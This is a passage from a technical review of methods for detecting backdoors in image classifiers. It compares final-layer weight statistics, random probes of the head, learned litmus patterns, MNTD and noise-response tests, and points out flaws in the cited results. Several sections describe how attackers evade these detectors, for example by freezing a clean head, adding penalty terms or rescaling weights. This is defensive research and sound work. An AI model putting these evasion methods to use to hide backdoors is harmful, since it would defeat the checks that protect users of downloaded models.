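When the head has several layers, the response depends on the weights of all of them, so a test that examines only the final layer can miss what the probes detect. On the VGG16 models in the patch experiment, the average-weight test detected 1 of the 32 trained on CIFAR-10 and 18 of the 40 trained on GTSRB, a set of traffic signs in 43 classes. HTell detected all 72. DFBScanner also had weaker results on CIFAR-10 networks with several fully connected layers. In the DFBScanner preprint, Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because the backdoor's trace is spread over those layers and so diluted in the last one.

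The hidden-layer formula also explains the SqueezeNet exception more exactly. At each position in the grid, the ReLU's input is Gaussian with standard deviation σ‖wᵢ‖. If there is no bias, the mean after the ReLU is about 0.4 × σ‖wᵢ‖, and averaging over many positions brings the logit close to this value. A longer row therefore raises the mean logit in SqueezeNet, whereas in an ordinary linear head it increases only the logit's spread. If one of ten rows has length 2 and the others have length 1, its class gets a probability of about 0.14 when σ = 1 and 0.27 when σ = 3. This agrees with Yu and colleagues' advice to use a large σ.

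Yu and colleagues also tested HTell on heads with two hidden layers, and the result is harder to explain. The attacker backdoors an encoder, a backbone trained on unlabelled pictures, and other people then train their own heads on it. The heads classified either GTSRB traffic signs or the digits in photographs of house numbers. HTell detected 119 of the 120 backdoored classifiers and flagged none of the 60 clean ones, while the average-weight test detected only 3 of the 120.

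These attacks don't poison the data that the head trains on, so the accumulation argument gives no reason to expect a trace in the head. Yu and colleagues argue that the attack still produces an abnormal decision boundary around the target class, but they don't show how. They also don't say how many encoders they used. If all the classifiers for one attack shared a single encoder, the 120 models are far from 120 independent tests. HTell might then be detecting some other difference between the clean and backdoored encoders' features, such as their scale, which would affect how the heads train.

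### Comparing probe distributions

Yu and colleagues tested the choice of probes by running HTell with both distributions on four architectures. Each cell gives the true-positive rate, then the false-positive rate, in per cent.

| Architecture | Sign of features | Uniform probes | Gaussian probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Non-negative | 99.1 / 1.1 | 81.3 / 8.2 |
| VGG16 | Non-negative | 98.7 / 0.0 | 75.0 / 12.5 |
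| EfficientNet | Both | 62.5 / 10.0 | 96.8 / 0.0 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Both | 57.1 / 9.1 | 98.1 / 1.1 |

Using the wrong distribution makes both error rates worse on every architecture. For ResNet-18 and PreActResNet-18, the results agree with the calculation for linear heads. Uniform probes are very sensitive to a row's average weight, which a backdoor tends to raise only when features are non-negative. Gaussian probes respond to an increase in the row's norm, whatever its average weight.

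Probes drawn from the wrong distribution still detect more than half of the backdoored models. Some backdoors probably change several properties of the head at once, and a raised bias has a similar effect with either distribution. Yu and colleagues don't say in the preprint whether they recalibrated the threshold for each distribution. If they reused the threshold chosen for the better distribution, some of the drop in detection comes from the threshold rather than the probes.

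### Comparing ways to score the responses

Yu and colleagues also compared the average and the L2 norm with two other scores: the share of probes that the head assigns to a class, and the class's largest logit on any probe. The table again gives true-positive and false-positive rates as percentages. TinyImageNet is a set of photographs in 200 classes.

| Score | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet | Overall |
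|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 100 / 0 | 97.29 / 10.9 | 99.31 / 1.71 | 99.18 / 3.58 | 98.99 / 5.2 |
| L2 norm | 100 / 0 | 96.57 / 3.4 | 99.27 / 1.14 | 97.48 / 2.4 | 98.47 / 2.1 |
| Share of probes | 100 / 10 | 89.29 / 4.77 | 98.41 / 4.0 | 96.0 / 5.95 | 96.49 / 4.9 |
| Largest logit | 90 / 45 | 79.43 / 3.4 | 89.94 / 2.29 | 69.58 / 4.75 | 83.71 / 13.0 |

The overall false-positive rate for the largest logit is given as 13.0%, which looks wrong because the rates for the four datasets imply 22 false alarms on 426 clean models, or 5.2%. The other overall false-positive rates are consistent with their per-dataset rates.

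Even with that correction, the largest logit is clearly the worst of the four. It depends on a single probe, and it doesn't compare the class with the others, so a clean network whose logits are all large can get a high score.

The share of probes does compare the classes, but it ignores the size of the lead. A class that is barely ahead on every probe has a share of 100%. Clean networks can also assign most or all noise inputs to one class. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) fed a million random noise images to a clean digit classifier with 99.2% accuracy, which classified most of them as an 8. They also fed a million images of patterned noise to networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and both GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet assigned every image to the same class. These results don't transfer directly to a head fed with random features, because the noise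 passed through the whole network and the patterned images were much smaller than the ones the networks had trained on.

The choice between the average and the L2 norm is closer than Yu and colleagues suggest when they call the average best overall. The average detects about 25 more of the 4,850 backdoored models, but it raises 22 false alarms on the 426 clean ones, compared with 9 for the norm. Most of the extra false alarms come from CIFAR-10, where the average raises 16 and the norm 5. HTell raises only 4 on CIFAR-10 in the main benchmark, where it uses the norm for PreActResNet-18 and the average for nearly everything else. If the thresholds were the same in both experiments, PreActResNet-18 must account for at least 12 of the 16. Yu and colleagues say the norm suits this network better because its latent features are highly concentrated, but they don't explain why concentrated features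 would cause false alarms with the average.

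## Reading the final-layer weights directly

A linear head's response to random probes depends only on its weights and biases, so a defender who can read those can skip the probes. The 2021 test by Fields and colleagues, which later papers call DQ, uses only the average weight for each class, while DFBScanner uses up to 62 numbers per class.

### The outlier test on average weights

If a backdoor raises the target row's average weight, as Fields and colleagues expect, that average should be an outlier. Their test averages the weights in each row, sorts the averages and calculates

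Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest)

This is Dixon's Q, a statistic from 1950 for finding a single outlier in a small sample. If Q exceeds a cut-off, the test flags the model and reports the class with the largest average as the target.

For example, a head with eight classes might have average weights, in thousandths, of −12, −9, −7, −6, −4, −3, −1 and 14. The gap between the top two is 15 and the full range is 26, so Q is 15/26, or 0.58. Dixon's table gives a cut-off of 0.468 for eight values at 90% confidence, so the test flags the model. If the largest average were 8 instead of 14, Q would be 9/20, or 0.45, and the model would pass.

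Adding the same amount to every average, or multiplying them all by the same positive factor, leaves Q unchanged. Networks with very different weight scales can therefore use the same cut-off, and in principle the defender needs no reference models.

The tabulated cut-offs rely on the assumption that the values other than the outlier are roughly normally distributed, according to NIST's software manual page *Dixon Test*. The software accepts only 3 to 30 values, so it cannot handle the 43 classes of GTSRB or the 200 of TinyImageNet.

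For eight to ten values, NIST also uses a different denominator, the largest value minus the second smallest. This matters when one clean class has an unusually low average. If the lowest average in the example were −30 instead of −12, the original Q would fall to 15/44, or 0.34, and the test would miss the backdoor even though the target row hadn't changed. The NIST version gives 15/23, or 0.65, in both cases, well above its 90% cut-off of 0.478.

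Neither version works well with two target classes. If a second backdoor raised the second-largest average from −1 to 12, the gap would shrink to 2 and Q to 0.08. NIST uses the term "masking" for this problem, in which one outlier hides another.

### What the test detected in 2021

Fields and colleagues tried the test on 174 backdoored and 502 clean image classifiers from TrojAI, the US research programme on backdoors. The models came from seven architecture families, and the attacks poisoned 2% to 50% of the training data. Some triggers were small coloured polygons, and others were Instagram filters applied to the whole picture.

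The error rates for these models were found by varying the threshold, not by using the cut-offs in Dixon's table, so the thresholds come from the same models as the results. At a threshold of 0.38, the test missed 2% of the models with polygon triggers and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. The paper's introduction gives nearly the same figures, 98% detected with under 4% false alarms, for the whole collection, but they apply only to the models with polygon triggers.

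The results for filters are less clear because the paper's text and table disagree. In the text, Fields and colleagues report that a threshold of 0.3 missed 2% of the filter models with 9% false alarms, but their table lists 16.3% missed at the same false-alarm rate. The table is probably right, because it also shows the test missing 4.7% of the filter models even when it flags 44.6% of the clean ones. They also note that more of the filter models had a low Q.

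Q tended to be higher when the attacker had poisoned more of the data, with a correlation of 0.27 for polygons and 0.51 for filters. An attacker who poisons more data usually gets a more reliable trigger but also makes the target row easier to spot.

On one network design trained on GTSRB, the test separated 40 backdoored models from 20 clean ones without error. The target class stood out whether it had 210 training images or 2,250, so its high average wasn't just a result of class size. In two face-recognition networks with 2,000 classes, the target again had by far the largest average. When Yu and colleagues later tried the test on more attacks and architectures, it detected only about 60% of the backdoored models, and the rate varied widely between architectures.

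An attacker who knows about the test can train against it. Fields and colleagues removed the outlier by adding a penalty to the training loss for any gap between the target row's average and the overall average. Clean accuracy fell from 97.6% to 95.8% and attack success from 99.1% to 98.3%. The penalty also moved many of the target row's weights to nearly the same small negative value. This is clearly visible in a plot of the weights, but Q doesn't measure it.

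### DFBScanner's 62 indicators

DFBScanner checks for several kinds of trace because a backdoor doesn't always raise the target class's average weight. It starts from 12 basic indicators, each giving one number per class.

| Family | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Distribution | Average weight; its absolute value; variance; standard deviation |
| Norm | Average absolute weight; length of the row; "energy", a softmax of the mean squared weights |
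| Bias | Bias; bias plus the sum of the weights; rescaled bias plus rescaled average weight |
| Direction and certainty | Average cosine distance from the rows; a "certainty" score based on the sum of the weights |

Each basic indicator has four further versions, all of which compare a class with the others. The first is the z-score, the number of standard deviations between the class and the mean of all classes, and the second is the absolute distance from that mean divided by the range. The other two measure how far the class lies above an upper limit or below a lower one, both based on quartiles. Including the basic versions, that makes 60 indicators, and two combinations of average weight and bias bring the total to 62.

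The set of indicators contains much less independent information than its size suggests. A row's energy increases with its length, so these two indicators always rank the classes in the same order. The variance and the standard deviation also give identical rankings. An indicator's z-score and its distance above the upper limit preserve its ranking, while its distance below the lower limit reverses it.

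For a linear head, the indicators cover the main quantities that HTell's probes respond to, including the length of the row. The bias plus the sum of the weights is the logit for a feature vector of all ones, which is close to what uniform probes measure.

Yu and colleagues tested each indicator on 780 backdoored models, counting how often the class with the highest value was the true target. The row's length and energy were the best single indicators on most architectures. The best indicator was right for 67.3% of the models on CIFAR-10, 89.3% on TinyImageNet and 94.3% on GTSRB, so no single indicator was enough to identify the target reliably on CIFAR-10.

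Independent work on weight norms seems at first to contradict this. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, compared the norms of whole weight matrices in clean and backdoored ResNets from TrojAI. They expected larger norms in the backdoored models, but the distributions overlapped so much that the average norm predicted backdoors no better than guessing. A classifier trained on each layer's norm reached only 64% accuracy.

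The two findings are compatible, because DFBScanner compares the classes within a model and doesn't rely on backdoored models having larger weights overall. Suppose a final layer has 200 rows of length 1 and a backdoor doubles one of them. That row is an obvious outlier, but the norm of the whole matrix rises by only 0.7%, which ordinary differences between training runs could easily hide.

### From indicators to a verdict

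DFBScanner uses only a subset of the indicators because some are redundant or unhelpful for a given network. To choose the subsets, Yu and colleagues ran four standard selection methods on their reference models, including logistic regression with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful indicators to zero. They kept the smallest subset with the highest F1 score, which combines the true-positive rate with the share of alarms that are correct. The best single subset for all models had 55 indicators, but the most accurate version of DFBScanner uses a separate subset for each pairing of architecture and dataset.

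To scan a model, DFBScanner averages the chosen indicators for each class, which gives a list of class scores s. It compares this list with s̄, the average list for clean reference models, by calculating the cosine between them:

cos(s, s̄) = Σᵢ sᵢ s̄ᵢ / (√Σᵢ sᵢ² × √Σᵢ s̄ᵢ²)

(The formula in the preprint lacks the square roots, presumably a misprint.) If the cosine is below a threshold λ, DFBScanner flags the model and identifies the class with the highest score as the target.

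Suppose clean models score 0.4 on each of ten classes, and a suspect model scores 0.4 on nine and 0.9 on the tenth. The cosine similarity between their score vectors is 0.949. With 200 classes and the same single outlier, it is 0.996. A threshold that suits ten classes would miss the backdoor in the 200-class model, which is one reason to set λ separately for each dataset.

Comparing a model with a clean profile has two advantages over setting a limit on the highest score. It allows for classes that score high even in clean models, for example because the training set is unbalanced. It can also detect all-to-all attacks, in which no single class has to stand out. DFBScanner flagged all 120 all-to-all models that Yu and colleagues tested.

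But the profile has one entry for each class, so the reference models must have the same classes in the same order as the suspect. A defender who downloads a classifier with an unfamiliar set of labels would have to train new reference models for it.

Yu and colleagues also tried a version that compares models with the same architecture and dataset and flags those whose scores differ most from the rest, so it needs no clean profile or preset threshold. With three backdoored models added to the clean ones in each group, it detected 51 of the 54 backdoored models and flagged none of the 382 clean ones. It works only if most of the downloaded models are clean and the defender has enough models of the same kind to compare.

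### How accurate DFBScanner is

In the abstract, Yu and colleagues describe a benchmark of over 5,000 backdoored models and report a true-positive rate of 97.17% and a false-positive rate of 0.95%, but those rates come from a smaller set of 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models. On the full all-to-one benchmark of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, the false-positive rate is more than four times as high. Each table cell gives the true-positive rate, then the false-positive rate, in per cent.

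| Dataset | Smaller set | Full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.33 / 1.52 | 90.16 / 7.14 |
| GTSRB | 99.03 / 0 | 98.41 / 0.67 |
| TinyImageNet | 97.86 / 2.27 | 98.21 / 7.14 |
| All | 97.17 / 0.95 | 97.22 / 4.19 |

DFBScanner raised 2 false alarms on the 210 clean models in the smaller set and 16 on the 382 in the full set. If the smaller set is a random part of the full one, as the preprint describes, then 14 of the 16 false alarms were on the 172 models left out. With the same thresholds for both sets, a split this uneven would happen by chance only about once in a thousand draws. The preprint doesn't explain this split. The full set's false-alarm rate of 4.19% is the better estimate because it is based on more clean models.

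The false-positive rate also depends on the reference models. With three other reference sets, it ranged from about 2.6% to 3.1% on the full benchmark. One of these sets contained only half of the attacks for each pairing of architecture and dataset. With that set, detection fell by 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.4 on TinyImageNet. So DFBScanner doesn't need an example of every attack, at least when the attacks are as similar as the ones in this benchmark.

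Yu and colleagues also trained models to evade DFBScanner. In one attack they penalised differences between the rows and between the biases, which cut detection to 65.0% on CIFAR-10 and 56.7% on GTSRB. In the other they froze a clean final layer, which cut detection to 11.7% and 2.5%.

The two May 2026 preprints report different effects from freezing the layer. In the DFBScanner preprint, it lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points and attack success by 8 to 9, whereas in the HTell preprint neither fell by as much as a point. Both preprints used CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and neither explains the difference. If the HTell figures are right, an attacker can evade either detector with almost no loss of clean accuracy or attack success.

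### Networks with several fully connected layers

In the main benchmark, DFBScanner was weakest with two architectures on CIFAR-10. It detected 80% of the backdoored VGG16 models and 66% of those based on CNN6, a small network with six convolutional layers, compared with 96% to 100% for the other four architectures.

VGG16 and CNN6 both end in more than one fully connected layer, and Yu and colleagues attribute DFBScanner's missed detections to the backdoor's trace being diluted across those layers. On GTSRB, DFBScanner detected 96.5% of the VGG16 models and 98.6% of the CNN6 models. Yu and colleagues suggest that having more classes reduces the dilution.

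The DFBScanner paper doesn't test this explanation, and some of its results don't fit it. CNN2, a small network for MNIST, also has two fully connected layers and only ten classes, yet DFBScanner detected every backdoored CNN2 model. There were only ten of these, all with the BadNets attack, but the type of attack can't explain the whole difference, because on CIFAR-10 DFBScanner detected 8 of 32 CNN6 models that also had BadNets patches. A direct test would be to retrain CNN6 with a single fully connected layer and see whether detection improves.

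HTell seems to do better on these networks. On CIFAR-10, it missed 18 of 700 backdoored models across seven architectures, including VGG16 and CNN6. Even if all 18 were VGG16 or CNN6 models, it would have missed 18 of about 200, while DFBScanner missed 54 of 200. The two benchmarks share most of their attacks but aren't identical, so the comparison is rough.

Probing should have an advantage over reading the weights when the head has a hidden layer. Suppose someone multiplies a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by four and divides its outgoing weights by four. With ReLU, the unit's output is then four times as large, but its effect on every logit is unchanged. DFBScanner's indicators may change because the final-layer weights are different, while HTell's probes get exactly the same responses. An attacker could use this rescaling to shrink the weights that make the target row stand out.

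Probing loses this advantage if the rescaling happens between the backbone and the head. An attacker can make one latent feature four times as large and divide the matching weights in the head by four, which again leaves the network's predictions unchanged. Because HTell's probes don't pass through the backbone, they don't grow with the feature, so HTell's responses can change too.

### Access and cost compared with probing

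Anyone with the model file can easily read the final layer or probe the head. HTell's ability to work without reading the weights would matter only for a model that accepts feature vectors but hides its weights, which is unusual.

DFBScanner takes about 1 millisecond per model on an ordinary processor when it uses indicators selected for each architecture and dataset. HTell takes about 14 milliseconds on the same type of processor. On a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, DFBScanner takes about 5 milliseconds and HTell about 83. With all 62 indicators, DFBScanner averages 728 milliseconds and takes 2.8 seconds for a TinyImageNet model. Its timings exclude loading the model's parameters, which could easily take longer than the scan.

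Most of the compute goes into training the reference models, which are still needed when a detector reads more of the network. Huster and colleagues' main detector is a linear classifier trained on weights from across the network, and it needs many labelled models of the same architecture.

It also has to account for the order of the hidden units. Two networks trained from different random starting weights can learn the same units in a different order, so the same position in a weight matrix doesn't mean the same thing in both. Huster and colleagues found that their basic detector could do little or no better than guessing on such networks, and that sorting the weights in each matrix by size helped greatly. DFBScanner's averages, norms and cosines don't depend on the order of the features, so it doesn't need sorting.

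After several years of TrojAI competitions, Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis was fast and worked best on smaller models when reference models were available. It was much less effective on large, complex architectures, where the traces of a backdoor were too faint to distinguish from ordinary variation. Their findings cover methods that read weights throughout the network, and include tasks other than image classification. A method that reads only the final layer may degrade less as the backbone grows, and DFBScanner detected 96.8% of the backdoored vision transformers in its benchmark. However, those models were 200-class classifiers that the detector's developers had trained and backdoored themselves.

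## Probing the whole network with fixed or noisy inputs

Probes submitted as images pass through both the backbone and the head, so they can reveal a backdoor even if the attacker froze a clean head. An attacker also can't change the result by rescaling weights between the backbone and the head. A defender who can submit images and read the score of every class doesn't need the model file.

The drawback of random images is that they almost never contain the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a white 3 × 3 patch in one corner of a greyscale picture, and the network recognises it when all nine pixels exceed 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. A random image meets this condition about once in a billion tries. Some detectors avoid this problem by learning their probes from known backdoored models. Others use noise so strong that it often activates the trigger's features by chance.

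### Learning the probes from reference models

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, trained a few images together with a classifier that reads the logits they produce. Each reference model fₙ has a label cₙ, which is 1 if the model is backdoored and 0 if it is clean. Training searches for the images z₁ to z_M and the classifier h that minimise

Σₙ L(h(fₙ(z₁), …, fₙ(z_M)), cₙ) + λ Σₘ R(zₘ)

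The first term is small when h classifies the reference models correctly. R sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the second term is small when the images are smooth. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The classifier is a single layer followed by softmax. With ten images and the 43 classes of GTSRB, its input is 430 logits.

Backpropagation through the reference models adjusts the pixels of the images, while the models' weights stay fixed. Kolouri and colleagues also switched off random parts of the reference models during training to make the images depend less on any particular network. Testing a new model then requires one forward pass per image, which took 10 to 20 milliseconds in total.

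They trained 1,000 models for CIFAR-10, 1,800 for MNIST and 2,000 each for TinyImageNet and two GTSRB architectures, about half of them backdoored. Every backdoor had one source class and one target class. They fitted the images on part of each collection and tested them on the rest, which had different triggers. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The noise column uses the same kind of classifier with random images in place of the learned ones.

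| Dataset and type of network | 10 noise images | 1 learned | 5 learned | 10 learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VGG | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GTSRB, VGG | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| GTSRB, ResNet | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Noise worked reasonably well only on MNIST, where a single noise image reached 0.94 and ten images did worse. The classifier may have overfitted with ten images because they gave it ten times as many logits.

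Kolouri and colleagues think the learned images work because each becomes a collage of many possible triggers. If so, the images should work best on triggers similar to those in the reference models. The test triggers were new but generally came from the same handmade set of 20 and had the same size. There is some evidence that similarity matters from a GTSRB test with different sizes. Five images trained on models with 7 × 7 triggers had an AUC of 0.83 on models with 5 × 5 triggers, and the reverse gave 0.80. With matching sizes, the AUC was at least 0.88.

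### Covering attacks the defender has not seen

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, also trained probes and a classifier together, but they used a much wider range of backdoors in the reference models. Their method, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), makes each triggered picture with the formula

x̂ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ ((1 − α) t + α x)

Here m is the mask, t is the pattern and α is its transparency. An α of 0 gives a solid patch like the one in *BadNets*. An α of 0.9 with a mask that covers the whole picture gives a faint overlay. For each backdoored reference model, Xu and colleagues chose the mask, pattern, transparency and target class at random, along with a poisoning rate between 5% and 50%.

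They trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored reference models per task and learned ten probes. The defender in their experiments had only 2% of the original training set, so the reference models were poor. On CIFAR-10, the clean reference models were 39% accurate, compared with 61% for the clean models under test. Detection still achieved an average AUC of 0.97 over nine tests covering images, speech, electricity use and film reviews. Preparation for MNIST took about 14 hours, nearly all of it spent training reference models, and each scan then took 2.6 milliseconds.

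All the reference backdoors had a single target class, but MNTD also detected other kinds. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.99 both for all-to-all attacks and for an attack that retrains a finished network without its original data. It was 0.93 for a backdoor that stays dormant until the user fine-tunes the network, and between 0.89 and 0.98 for five new trigger shapes. The all-to-all result is the most useful of these because an outlier test needs one class to stand out, whereas MNTD's classifier can use any consistent difference between clean and backdoored outputs.

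The detector depended heavily on having backdoored models in its training set. When Xu and colleagues trained a version of the detector on clean models alone, its AUC was nearly 1 on the electricity data but no better than guessing on film reviews and one of the MNIST attacks.

### New architectures and deliberate evasion

Learned probes depend on the networks used to train them, so a new architecture is a harder test than a new trigger. Kolouri and colleagues tested their learned images on networks with random depths and widths. The images still detected backdoors, but they were somewhat less sensitive when transferred between the VGG and ResNet families.

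Xu and colleagues used six architectures that classify pictures as dogs or cats. They trained the probes on five and tested them on the sixth, and the AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. Each test had only 16 clean and 16 backdoored models, so any of these figures could be off by several points.

*Odyssey* (2020), which introduced a new collection of clean and backdoored models, found a larger drop. Universal litmus patterns classified 54% to 63% of the models correctly on three of the four datasets it lists, and 96.5% on the fourth, apparently made up of TinyImageNet models like the ones Kolouri and colleagues had used. *Odyssey* attributes the poor results to the difficulty of finding patterns that work across architectures. MNTD did significantly better in the same comparison. The original AUCs for litmus patterns are therefore a fair guide to performance only when the defender can train reference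 models that closely resemble the suspect model.

An attacker who has the probes and the classifier can evade either method by adding the classifier's score to the training loss. Both groups tried this, and the backdoored models passed as clean. Evading MNTD barely reduced accuracy or attack success.

Xu and colleagues responded by fixing the classifier's weights at random values and training only the probes. The defender can draw new weights for each batch of suspect models and reuse the reference models, which take a lot of computation to train. An attacker who trains against one random classifier doesn't know which one the defender will use. Against this attack, the AUC averaged 0.89 over the nine tests but fell to 0.76 for blended triggers on CIFAR-10.

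### Raising the noise level

Random probes don't have to be learned, and with enough noise they can activate the features that respond to a trigger without containing the trigger. As a toy example, suppose one unit adds up the nine pixels where the white patch would be. The patch gives a sum of 9, while Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ gives a random sum with standard deviation 3σ. The sum exceeds 9 in about 0.1% of noise images when σ is 1, in 16% when σ is 3 and in 38% when σ is 10. This works only if pixel values can go far outside their normal range.

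Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020), in *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*, built a detector on this kind of response. They add noise of strength σ to a set of images, run them through the network and calculate

T = share of noisy images whose highest class probability exceeds γ

They repeat this for increasing σ and plot T against σ. T rises slowly for a clean network but quickly towards 1 for a backdoored one, because the backdoored network assigns the noisy images to the target class with high confidence. Images of pure noise gave nearly the same curves as noisy photographs, so the test needs no data.

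Their analysis of weak noise supports this account. If gᵢ is the gradient of a logit with respect to pixel i, and ηᵢ is the noise at that pixel before scaling by σ, the logit changes by approximately

ΔZ ≈ σ Σᵢ gᵢ ηᵢ

The noise averages zero, so the change it causes also averages zero. The shift towards the target class must therefore come from the network's non-linear parts. In the toy example, a ReLU would replace the negative sums with 0 and keep the positive ones, so the unit's average output would grow with σ. Units that detect ordinary features also respond to strong noise, so the network predicts the target class only if the trigger's features have a stronger effect on the logits.

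The table gives T for pure noise at γ = 0.95, with a 3 × 3 patch as the trigger. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Dataset and network | σ | T, clean model | T, backdoored models | Backdoored models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet5 | 4 | 11.1% | 65.9–96.6% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10 | 18.9% | 93.6–99.9% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 30 | 0.4% | 96.0–99.9% | 5 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 100 | 0.0% | 98.8–99.9% | 2 |
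| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet | 6 | 0.3% | 43.6–99.9% | 3 |

Another 15 models, with a watermark as the trigger, all scored 100%. Each test took less than two seconds.

The separation is wide, but each combination of network and dataset had only one clean model, so the results can't give a false-positive rate. Erichson and colleagues also chose σ after looking at the curves, picking values where the clean and backdoored models differed greatly. These values range from 4 to 100, and a defender with no backdoored models for comparison wouldn't know which to use. A clean model can also look suspicious if its training stopped too soon. In a clean ResNet-18, T grew with σ early in training and became less sensitive to noise later.

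These results seem to contradict Kolouri and colleagues' results with noise inputs, where the AUC on CIFAR-10 was only 0.59, but the two set-ups differ. Kolouri and colleagues kept the pixels within their normal range, and their classifier took a weighted sum of the logits, which is a poor way to detect a dominant class when you don't know which class it will be. Their backdoors also worked on a single source class, so noise that activates the trigger's features may have no effect unless it also activates features of the source class. Neither paper varies these factors separately, so we can't tell which matters most.

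Erichson and Mahoney later took part in TrojAI with a team whose detector Reese and colleagues list under weight statistics. Reese and colleagues name weight analysis and trigger inversion as the two main strategies to emerge from the programme.

### Adding noise at every layer

Ren and Li (2024), in *ProP*, add the noise inside the network. The output of layer l becomes

a⁽ˡ⁾ = φ(z⁽ˡ⁾) + ε

where z⁽ˡ⁾ is the layer's weighted sum, φ is its activation function and ε is Gaussian noise. They feed in random images, record the predicted class each time and calculate the share of predictions that each class receives. The noise has a standard deviation of 100, so the image hardly affects the result. The defender needs the model file to add the noise, but doesn't compute any gradients.

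In backdoored models, the target class received nearly all the predictions. The noise added just before the final layer can't explain this by itself. It acts as a Gaussian probe of the head, like HTell's, and is strong enough that the biases hardly matter. If a linear head without biases assigns a vector h to the target class, then −h gives that class the lowest logit. When h and −h are equally likely, no class can receive more than half of the predictions. The rest of the effect must come from noise that has passed through earlier layers, where functions such as ReLU turn it into features with non-zero averages, so ProP does test the backbone.

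Ren and Li summarise the shares in a "benign score":

β = (1 − p_max) × s_rest / s_all

Here p_max is the largest share, s_all is the standard deviation of all the shares, and s_rest is the standard deviation of the shares other than the largest. If ten classes receive 20, 16, 14, 12, 10, 8, 7, 6, 4 and 3% of the predictions, β is about 0.65. If one class receives 98% and another 2%, β is below 0.001.

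According to Ren and Li, β is 1 when all the shares are equal, but it is actually undefined there because both standard deviations are zero. β can also be misleading when the shares are nearly equal. If one class receives 19% and the other nine receive 9% each, s_rest is zero and so is β, as if the model had an overwhelming target class. The largest share would be a safer measure.

Ren and Li tested five attacks on three datasets, averaging β over ten models for each configuration. The average for clean models was 0.31 on CIFAR-100, 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on GTSRB, while those for backdoored models ranged from 0 to 0.10. They report 100% detection with an empirically chosen threshold. They don't give a separate false-positive rate, and the averages don't show how much individual models vary.

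Another of their experiments casts doubt on the perfect score. They used the BadNets attack to backdoor small GTSRB networks with different numbers of convolutional layers. With six layers, β was 0.253, close to the clean average on CIFAR-100. It fell to 0.066 with seven layers, 0.015 with eight and 0.003 with nine. Ren and Li conclude that the score is reliable only for networks with enough capacity. Depth itself may also lower the score, since a deeper network adds noise more times and could concentrate its predictions even without a backdoor. The paper doesn't report scores for clean networks of the same depths, which would settle this.

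### Where the probe enters

The detectors differ in where the probe enters, whether it is random, and whether preparing it requires backpropagation. The last column does not count training the reference models, which always uses backpropagation.

| Detector | Entry point | Probe | Backpropagation to prepare the probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal litmus patterns | Input image | Learned | Yes, through the reference models |
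| MNTD | Input image | Learned | Yes, through the reference models |
| Noise response | Input image | Random | No |
| ProP | Every layer | Random | No |
| HTell | Head | Random | No |

None of them needs gradients from the suspect model, unlike detectors such as MM-BD, which start from noise images and then run a gradient search.

Among the methods that test the whole network, learned probes have the best evidence because they were tested on hundreds of clean models. However, they need a large set of reference models for each task, and they work less well when that set doesn't include the suspect model's architecture. Probing with strong noise takes much less preparation, but the evidence for it comes from few clean models or from averages.

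A defender can also insert probes between the image input and the head. Yu and colleagues moved HTell's probes back to the last block of the backbone and tested them on models designed to evade HTell. Each table cell gives the share of backdoored models detected.

| Evasion method | Dataset | Probes enter at the head | Probes enter one block earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen clean head | CIFAR-10 | 10.7% | 92.1% |
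| Frozen clean head | GTSRB | 5.0% | 89.3% |
| Penalty on differences between classes in the head | CIFAR-10 | 53.6% | 78.6% |
| Penalty on differences between classes in the head | GTSRB | 38.6% | 69.3% |

The improvement with a frozen head would be expected if the backdoor had moved into the backbone. But Yu and colleagues give no false-positive rates for the new entry point, and they kept the settings they had chosen for the head. If the earlier entry point also raises the scores of clean models, it could produce more false alarms along with the extra detections. An attacker who expects probes at the last block could also freeze that block and train the backdoor into earlier layers, but Yu and colleagues didn't test this attack.

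## Setting the threshold and interpreting an alarm

Someone must choose a threshold before a detector's score can be used to classify a network as backdoored or clean, and a score that is suspicious for one network can be normal for another.

### Why no single cut-off works

For classifiers built on backdoored encoders, Yu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.179 with ten classes and 0.081 with 43. These thresholds aren't interchangeable. With ten classes, an even share of the probability is 0.1, so a threshold of 0.081 would flag every model. With 43 classes, an even share is about 0.023, and a class would need 7.7 times that to reach 0.179.

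Dividing the score by the even share doesn't give a universal cut-off either, because the two thresholds become 1.8 and 3.5. They differ partly because the largest of 43 values usually lies further above the average than the largest of ten. In the earlier example of a clean ten-class head with random rows, the largest average probability was about twice the even share. With 43 classes, it would typically be about 0.06, or more than 2.5 times the even share.

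The scale of the weights matters too. Doubling every weight in the ten-class head leaves its predictions unchanged but widens the gaps between the logits and raises the largest average probability from about 0.2 to about 0.3.

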